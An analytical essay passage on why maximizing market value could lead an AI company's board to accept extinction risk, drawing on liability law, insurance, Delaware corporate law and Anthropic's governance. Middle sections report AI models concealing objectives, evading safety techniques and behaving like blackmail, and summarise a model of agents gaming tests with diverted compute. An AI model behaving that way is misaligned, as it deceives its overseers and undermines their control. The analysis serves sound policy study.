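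Hanson accepted that markets would not price extinction itself. But he asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing 95 percent of capital, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to buy options that pay off in huge disasters.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias replied that such an option is worthless if its seller no longer exists. One added that if people expect property rights to vanish in any disaster that destroys 80 percent of value, nobody will buy the options, and market prices will make the risk look much lower than it is. The objection is strong for the largest losses, which Hanson needed for his conclusion about extinction. It is weaker for a loss of half, since some countries lost that much output in the Second World War and still had working markets afterward.

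Another weakness, which Hanson acknowledged, is that the formula assumes very large disasters follow the same pattern as small ones. One reader thought nuclear war would break this pattern because it would be hard to keep small. Extinction also need not destroy much capital, since a disease could kill everyone and leave the factories standing.

Actual option prices alone cannot show how likely a market crash is either. A reader found an option costing $0.65 that would pay $124 if the S&P 500 fell by 90 percent before the end of 2015. That is about half a cent per dollar of payout, so if a dollar were worth the same in the crash as today, the price would imply roughly a 0.5 percent chance. If people's consumption also fell by 90 percent and their risk aversion was 3, it would imply a chance of about 1 in 200,000.

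### Price histories come from survivors

Another problem with the US data behind Hanson's estimate is that they come from a market that survived. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) point out in *Survival* that studies of returns usually include only assets that lasted long enough to enter the data. Even if prices move randomly, removing the markets that fell too far makes the average return of the rest higher than investors could have expected beforehand.

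Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets to see how unusual the United States was. From 1921 to 1996, US share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, compared with a median of 0.8 percent in other countries. Goetzmann (2000), in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, gives 3.39 percent for the rest of the world when larger economies count for more, and concludes that the remaining gap is too small to explain the equity premium.

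Białkowski and Ronn think these figures still overstate returns in the markets that failed. Jorion and Goetzmann assumed that investors lost 75 percent when a market disappeared permanently, whereas Białkowski and Ronn argue for counting it as a total loss. Barro's 2006 model suggests that leaving out survivable disasters raises the measured equity premium by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Researchers can partly correct for a lost market because people elsewhere kept records of it, but their data can never include a world that ended. Suppose there had been a 1 percent chance of extinction every year for the past century. Humanity would have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving, and in Barro's 2005 model both shares and safe debt would have earned about one percentage point more each year than without that risk. Survivors would find no losses to offset that extra return. They also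 could not tell from these returns whether earlier investors had feared extinction or had been impatient, because the two have the same effect in the model.

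## Why maximizing market value can favor a gamble with extinction

The board of a hypothetical AI company is choosing between two plans. Under the cautious plan, the company would be worth $1.0 trillion and would add nothing to the risk of extinction. Under the fast plan, it would beat its rivals to a more powerful system and be worth $1.5 trillion, but the system would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone soon after launch. The directors have agreed to pick the plan that gives the company the higher market value.

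### The one-third threshold

The fast plan has a 90 percent chance of giving investors $1.5 trillion and a 10 percent chance of leaving no investors at all. Its expected market value is therefore $1.35 trillion, which beats the cautious plan by $350 billion. At a 20 percent risk of extinction it would be worth $1.2 trillion and would still win. The two plans are equal only when the risk reaches one third:

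highest acceptable extinction risk = 1 − (value of the cautious plan ÷ value of the fast plan if people survive)

If the fast plan doubled the company's value, the board would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. The formula includes only the two company values, so this limit would be the same if ten times as many people lived on Earth.

The board would tolerate even more risk if extinction came later, because shareholders would collect profits until then. If a company's profits are flat and its investors discount at 5 percent a year, a system that would kill everyone ten years after launch would make the fast plan worth more than the cautious one at any risk below about 55 percent. If extinction would come after 22 years, the fast plan would be worth slightly more even if extinction were certain. The effect is weaker for a young company whose profits lie mostly in the future. Anthropic,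 which makes the AI model Claude, for example, lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The boardroom figures are invented, but some real ones are of similar size. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit because they believed AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of extinction from AI above 10 percent.

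Those estimates cover the risk from AI in general, and one company's choice of plan would account for only part of it. That makes the fast plan look better to the board. If rivals will create a 10 percent risk whatever this company does, and its fast plan adds two percentage points, the cautious plan is worth $0.90 trillion and the fast plan $1.32 trillion.

The fast plan also lowers the value of every other company. If their shares are worth a total of $100 trillion, a 10 percent risk of extinction reduces their value by about $10 trillion, nearly 30 times what the plan adds to the AI company. An investor who owned every share in the world would prefer the cautious plan once the risk passed about half a percent. A board that maximizes only its own company's market value ignores the loss to other companies.

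### What the board would pay for safety

The board does have a financial reason to reduce the risk. For a company worth $1.5 trillion if humanity survives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about $15 billion to its market value. The directors should therefore be willing to spend up to $15 billion for that reduction, and up to $150 billion to remove the whole 10 percent risk. They reject the cautious plan because removing the risk that way costs $500 billion.

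Few companies have ever spent $15 billion on safety, so this is a real incentive. But the sum includes only the profits the company would otherwise lose, and nothing for the lives. With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The board would pay less than $200 to prevent each one, while US agencies would spend roughly $10 million.

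A smaller company has even less reason to be careful. If a start-up worth $1 billion created the same danger, avoiding each percentage point of risk would be worth only $10 million to its shareholders.

Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers's *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (2026). This doesn't show that market value favors caution, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

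Even a board that cared only about market value might welcome mandatory checks, since they would slow its rivals too. If the checks reduced the fast plan's value from $1.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion, the highest risk the board would accept would fall from 33 percent to about 9 percent, so it would reject the 10 percent gamble.

### Liability without a plaintiff

Lawsuits normally make companies pay for some of the harm they do to outsiders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when the harm exceeds everything the defendant owns. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to a $100,000 judgment the same as one that leads to a $30,000 judgment. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

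In Shavell's model, spending more on care, x, lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm H, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H. A company that is liable for every accident it causes, is indifferent to risk and owns only y, which is less than H, will instead minimize x + p(x) × y, and so take too little care.

The AI company can lose at most its own value, $1.5 trillion. It loses that amount whether a court takes everything it has or everyone dies. The board therefore has the same financial incentive to avoid extinction as to avoid a lawsuit that bankrupts the company.

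For survivable disasters, lawmakers could strengthen the incentive by abolishing limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not have to cover a company's unpaid debts. If a disaster killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each, the company would owe $10 trillion. It could pay at most $1.5 trillion, and the victims' families could pursue its shareholders for the rest. Unlimited liability would add no incentive to avoid extinction, because no claimants or shareholders would survive.

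Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care therefore removes the liability, whereas under strict liability, which applies regardless of care, it only makes an accident less likely. But a negligence rule still requires someone to bring a case after the accident and a court to judge how careful the company was.

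*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two common remedies. Governments can require companies to hold a certain amount of assets or to buy liability insurance before they do anything dangerous. Both rules can make companies more careful, but they may also exclude companies that have few assets and should be allowed to take part. Compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and it tends to make customers less careful when insurers cannot.

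### Insurance without a claimant

Companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the defendant would never otherwise have to pay.

Insurers may also be unable to sell enough cover. In its October 2026 prospectus for a planned stock market listing, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported. EconoTimes adds that insurers might lack the necessary expertise. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a far smaller bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

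The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved a similar shortage in US nuclear power by capping the industry's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the cap does not limit the actual harm.

Insurance that covers only extinction would be free, because nobody would be left to collect the payout. So a law requiring AI companies to buy it would give them no reason to be careful.

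Insurance against survivable catastrophes could still make companies safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can act as private regulators by charging riskier companies more, monitoring them and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Companies become safer only if these efforts outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that injure outsiders, since market forces already discourage companies from selling products that injure their own customers.

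Trout recommends requiring the leading AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for an AI insurance business that could gain from such a law, although the business did not fund the research. The proposed insurer would reduce the risk of extinction only if precautions against survivable catastrophes also happened to prevent extinction.

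### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes making companies pay for uninsurable disasters before they happen, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused an accident that its developer could afford to pay for, and the same conduct had risked something far worse, the court would add a sum for the disaster that might have happened.

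Punitive damages are meant to make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, as Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. For example, a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $10 billion. If it also has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger, a court would have to award $200 billion in punitive damages after that accident to give the company an expected cost of $10 billion.

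The award needed to cover a risk of extinction quickly becomes impossible to pay. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a harm of $80,000 trillion, so even a one in a million chance of extinction is an expected harm of $80 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident is 5 percent, the award would have to be $1.6 trillion for the expected payment to match that harm. This is more than the AI company in the boardroom is worth. For the 10 percent risk that its directors are considering, the award would have to be 100,000 times larger.

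At most, the court could then bankrupt the company, which is the problem Shavell described. Weil's plan therefore includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted his talk. It also includes strict liability, and in Noema he compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. But the insurance industry's capacity would still limit how much anyone could collect.

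The threat of bankruptcy after a near miss could still change the board's decision. Each percentage point added to the probability of such a bankruptcy lowers the fast plan's value by another $15 billion. The cautious plan would be worth more only if that probability exceeded 23 percent, on top of the 10 percent risk of extinction.

In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability deals poorly with uninsurable risks if warning shots (smaller accidents that reveal the danger) are unlikely. He adds that liability cannot cover the harm done when one lab's progress pushes others to move faster and take less care, because holding the first lab responsible would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

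Companies could also respond by preventing smaller accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In an online discussion of his proposal, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This is the right test in principle, but a court would have to estimate how much those precautions would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

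Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. For extinction, however, regulation still has the advantage that a regulator can stop a dangerous plan before anything goes wrong, while the courts Weil relies on have to wait for an accident that may never happen.

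### Whether smaller failures would come first

A board that cares only about market value might still spend a lot on safety, because the failures that precede extinction could be expensive and leave shareholders alive to bear the losses. An AI system capable of escaping human control might first break into a customer's network or sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customer trust, according to EconoTimes.

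Suppose the fast plan also carries a 20 percent chance of a survivable failure that costs the company $1.0 trillion, in addition to the 10 percent chance of extinction. Its expected value falls to $1.15 trillion, which is still higher than the cautious plan's, but the board has more reason to pay for safety. The table shows what four possible safety measures would be worth to the company.

| Safety measure | Extinction risk afterward | Risk of survivable failure afterward | Value to the company |
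|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the extinction risk only | 5% | 20% | $75 billion |
| Halve the risk of survivable failure only | 10% | 10% | $100 billion |
| Halve both | 5% | 10% | $175 billion |
| Remove nine-tenths of the risk of survivable failure only | 10% | 2% | $180 billion |

If both dangers have the same causes, a measure that halves one will also halve the other. The board would then pay up to $175 billion for it, more than twice what the reduction in extinction risk is worth by itself. This is a serious argument for relying on commercial incentives, since the company would reduce the risk of extinction while protecting itself from lawsuits and lost customers.

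But the last measure in the table is worth slightly more and doesn't change the risk of extinction. A company might take this measure by training its system to avoid embarrassing mistakes without changing what the system would do if nobody could stop it. If the two measures cost the same and the board could choose only one, it would choose the one that doesn't reduce the risk of extinction. That measure could even make extinction more likely, by preventing a costly early failure that might have persuaded the company or a regulator to stop.

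The evidence on whether the two dangers share causes is mixed. In July 2026, a hacking incident involved OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was a visible and survivable failure of control, so fixing its causes might also prevent something worse. But Nolan reported that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A system that hid its aims until it was too powerful to stop would cause no expensive failures beforehand.

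To change the board's choice of plan, survivable failures would also need an expected cost above the fast plan's $350 billion lead. Anthropic's copyright settlement was less than a two-hundredth of that. A major AI accident could cost much more, particularly if governments shut down the product, but rivals would bear part of the loss. Trout compares such an accident to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and expects it to damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company therefore has too little reason to prevent it.

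Even if both risks had the same causes, the board would stop paying for safety too soon. After halving both risks, it could halve them again, which would be worth another $87.5 billion to the company. If the second halving cost $100 billion, the directors would decline and leave a 5 percent chance that everyone dies.

### A model of market discipline

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices can restrain AI systems whose goals differ from their owners'. The paper models an economy in which each company hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to a task its owner does not want, such as passing a software test without writing working software.

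The agent values both the company's profit and its score on the unauthorized task. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the more likely a disaster becomes that destroys part of everyone's output. Each agent chooses how much to divert by maximizing:

(expected share of profit kept × profit from useful work) + score from diverted work

If the disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of output, the expected share kept is 1 − q + ρq. A 10 percent chance of losing half of output leaves an expected share of 95 percent.

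In this model, prices discourage diversion. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI work make each remaining unit of that work more profitable, so the agents have a reason to do more of it.

The risk of disaster weakens this effect. A disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to them. They then divert more capacity, which raises the risk further. In one of Pinter's examples, where a disaster leaves only 1 percent of output, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3 percent of capacity or about 87 percent, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

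Owners also tend to buy too much AI capacity in the single-industry version. They account for a possible disaster when they value future profits, but each company treats the probability of disaster as fixed because it is too small to change it noticeably. In a numerical example, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 units would be best for people. With two industries, the result can reverse, because expanding AI in one can make useful work in the other more profitable and reduce diversion overall.

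Pinter asked four AI models for plausible inputs and collected twelve sets of answers. These implied that agents would divert between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of capacity, with a yearly chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. The risk of disaster added little to the diversion. These results are weak evidence that markets are keeping AI under control, because the low diversion comes largely from the AI models' guesses. Two of the 36 additional scenarios the models supplied implied chances of disaster of about 68 and 83 percent.

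Pinter's disaster always leaves survivors, which affects what owners will pay for future profits. The households in the model have a risk aversion of 1, so if a disaster leaves them with half as much, each dollar matters twice as much. These two effects cancel, so the price of a claim on a given stream of profits does not depend on how likely or severe the disaster is, as long as current spending stays the same. A 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves 1 percent of output would not lower the price. If the disaster left nobody alive, the same chance would lower the price by 10 percent, as in the boardroom example.

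The harm that Pinter's owners ignore grows with the severity of the disaster. Each added percentage point of probability reduces household welfare about 6.6 times as much if the disaster leaves 1 percent of output as it does if the disaster leaves half. Unlike these owners, the AI company in the boardroom is large enough to change the probability and knows it, but it counts only the effect on its own $1.5 trillion.

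Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for agents to earn credit for software that doesn't work. People are better off if all companies together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. But more verification does not always help people, because it raises wages and so makes useful AI work less profitable.

Another possible remedy in the model is to charge companies when they install AI capacity. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on both industries makes people better off, while a charge on only one can help or hurt depending on which industry pays. A charge has an advantage over damages and insurance because a government can collect it while everyone is still alive. In the boardroom example, an upfront charge of more than $350 billion on the fast plan would make the cautious plan the more valuable one, if the government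 could tell the two plans apart.

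## What company law and charters let a board do

The directors in the boardroom example accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction because they had agreed to maximize market value. US company law lets most boards refuse that gamble but seldom requires them to. The main rules come from Delaware, where most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated.

### The duty to shareholders

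Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders and not for themselves. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, has written that loyalty requires a good-faith strategy to maximize profits, though directors may take a long view of how to do it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is There Really a Fiduciary Duty to Destroy the Climate?*

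Judges rarely check whether a strategy maximizes profits. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption loses, however much the decision cost the company. A shareholder who wanted to force the AI company's directors to adopt the fast plan would therefore need more than the $350 billion difference in expected market value. The directors could reply that they doubted the forecasts, or that they feared an accident that would bring lawsuits and new regulation, and the court would almost certainly leave the choice to them.

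Directors can lose this protection if they reject profit as a goal. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), eBay owned about 28 percent of craigslist, a classified advertising site, and two men controlled the rest. To protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay even after their deaths, the two men adopted a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for an unwanted shareholder to build up a larger stake. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the pill down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not justify such a measure by a policy of not maximizing the company's value for its shareholders. The ruling did not stop craigslist from giving most of its advertisements away.

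An ordinary AI company's board could therefore probably choose the cautious plan if it gave business reasons. But it would take a real legal risk if it announced that it was sacrificing $350 billion of its shareholders' money for humanity. This gives directors a reason to describe moral choices as commercial ones, so outsiders can't easily tell how much a board would give up for safety.

Directors also have a duty to watch for danger. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that studied the 10 percent risk carefully and then accepted it would probably have met this duty, unless the plan broke the law. In 2025 Delaware made it easier for companies to defend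 deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, but it left these basic duties in place.

### Selling the company for cash

Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company. In 1985 the directors of Revlon, a cosmetics company, resisted a takeover by the financier Ronald Perelman and favored another bidder, partly because it promised to protect holders of the company's notes. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986) that once a sale was inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. Shareholders who take cash have no stake in what the company does next, so the sale is their last chance to profit from it.

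Suppose the AI company is for sale and receives two cash bids, $1.1 trillion from a buyer who would follow the cautious plan and $1.3 trillion from one who would follow the fast plan. If both deals were equally certain to close, an ordinary company's directors would have to take the higher bid, even if they believed the fast plan carried the 10 percent risk of extinction.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because the offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. That may be slightly too strong, because Delaware directors can often decline to sell at all if they honestly believe the company is worth more. But Twitter's directors would have found it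 difficult to claim that belief, given their own advisers' valuation.

### Whether staying alive is a shareholder interest

Hart and Zingales's argument for shareholder welfare suggests a way around these limits. Shareholders want to live, so a board that protects their lives is serving them. The CLS Blue Sky essay makes a similar case for climate policy, because "shareholders are people too" and directors' discretion should cover policies that improve shareholders' welfare but reduce profit.

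The Delaware courts have taken a narrower view. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the damage its business did to the rest of the economy, because most of its shareholders also own shares in many other companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to people as investors in that one company. The AI company's fast plan would reduce the value of other companies' shares by about $10 trillion, and under this ruling its directors need not consider that loss, even if their own shareholders bear it. The court was not considering threats to shareholders' lives, but it is hard to see why directors would have a duty to protect those lives if they have none to protect shareholders' other investments.

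The debate over climate damage has gone further than any debate over extinction. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog essay, profit maximization amounts to a duty to destroy the climate whenever doing so is profitable. This overstates a board's legal duty, since the essay also accepts that the business judgment rule leaves room for some climate-friendly decisions. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, has suggested more carefully that directors may have a privilege, but not a duty, to consider the climate. Similarly, in the case of extinction, a Delaware board may usually choose the cautious plan, but a shareholder who fears for their life can't force it to.

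Other places give boards more explicit permission. Canadian and British company law list the environment among the things directors can or should consider, and about two-thirds of US states have statutes that let boards weigh the interests of people other than shareholders. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary companies.

The law can also require a company to act, as when a Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its net carbon emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeals court later removed the figure but upheld the underlying obligation. Both courts relied on a general duty of care toward other people, which is why an environmental group could bring the case. The CLS Blue Sky essay wrongly treats this as a fiduciary duty, which directors owe to the company and its shareholders. For extinction, a duty of care is more useful than a fiduciary duty because people outside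 the company could go to court while they were still alive.

### Public benefit corporations

Delaware law lets a company avoid craigslist's difficulty by becoming a public benefit corporation. Its directors must then balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, states that its public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

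The statute doesn't specify how much weight each of these interests deserves. It protects any decision that informed directors make without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict. A public benefit corporation's directors could therefore choose the cautious plan and say openly that they were giving up $350 billion to protect 8 billion people. They could also choose the fast plan if they concluded that its medical benefits would outweigh the danger, or that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. A court would probably defer to either decision.

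Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's listing on November 19, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), and at that price about 24,000 shares would be enough. The people whom a company endangers can't sue under this rule unless they own that much stock, and a shareholder could sue over too much caution as well as too little.

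The public benefit corporations that already had listed shares, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little precedent for Anthropic. They are far smaller, and none makes a product that its own managers think might end humanity. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also expects competition, including from Chinese AI models with fewer restrictions, to put pressure on companies' safeguards.

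### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has added to the basic legal form with five classes of shares, which separate the right to a financial return from the right to make decisions. The table summarizes these classes, based on the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial return |
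|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, and together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

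The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' share normally decides the other three. According to the prospectus, public investors generally won't be able to affect the result of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this gives directors the right incentives when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond its own business. The argument has force because trustees who own no shares would gain nothing from the fast plan's extra $350 billion, and they would die with everyone else if it went wrong. The founders, by contrast, each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding.

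The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly by choosing its directors. A vacant seat reduces that influence. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left its directors with three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer.

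If the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no annual election could replace all the directors. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust's share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission.

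### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist people with money at stake. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company published the trust's terms, pointed out that shareholders could apparently override or abolish it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lawyers who helped design the trust had described this power as a safeguard for shareholders. They said the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

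The listing appears to have moved much of this power from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body. Its four trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

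Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust's rules if they thought it had broken them. They must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). A stake that large would cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with the $2 million needed for a suit over the balancing duty. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but the dispute would most likely be about their own conduct.

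It is still unclear who could stop a dangerous launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such a decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks properly and whether its plans for developing or releasing the model are adequate.

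The policy makes an exception that applies to the boardroom example, where the fast plan looked better once the directors assumed that rivals would create most of the danger anyway. If Anthropic's managers rely heavily on such reasoning, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement is a check on one of the easiest excuses for going ahead, but it comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter. Sharma also asks who would make sure that managers obtained the approvals before launch. He recommends that boards plan in advance for a 90-day delay, including its effect on cash and customers, so that they would be able to use their power.

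### When mission guardians fight investors

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have the opposite worry about the trust, that people with the power to override investors will use it badly and damage their own mission, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the company's license in Israel. Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value over the following months, although that period also included its unpopular bid for a GSK business. It then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, which the directors had tried to prevent.

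Their second example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Gioino reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, while Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The case suggests that directors with full legal authority may be unable to carry out a decision that employees and investors reject. Because accounts of the dismissal differ, it is weaker evidence of how a board would act on a safety warning.

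In June, before the prospectus appeared, Fried said he preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a large majority of investors could abolish the trust, and he expected that power to make trustees back down before going too far. His argument makes sense for disputes like the one over ice cream, but it is less reassuring about extinction. Investors would object most strongly to restraint that cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, so trustees who gave way under pressure might block small risks and allow the boardroom gamble. Founders with a majority of the general votes could resist investors for longer, if they wanted to.

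Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, who therefore has a role in enforcing them. Anthropic relies mainly on its shareholders, trustees and founders to enforce its own terms.

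But the foundation owns 26 percent of the business. If OpenAI faced the choice in the boardroom example, the fast plan would be worth an extra $91 billion to the foundation. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The chair of the safety committee sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces the problem. Altman or someone he designates still makes ordinary release decisions, so the committee would have to step in to stop a release. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask the state authorities to loosen the agreement if the agreement made it difficult to sell shares to the public.

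### Warning investors about extinction

Anthropic states in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan reported. Risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights the company's admissions that its models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

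These passages describe what could happen to an investment. Anthropic warns, for example, that outpacing its safety measures "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is unlikely to give a full account of either, since its legal purpose is to inform people deciding whether to buy shares.

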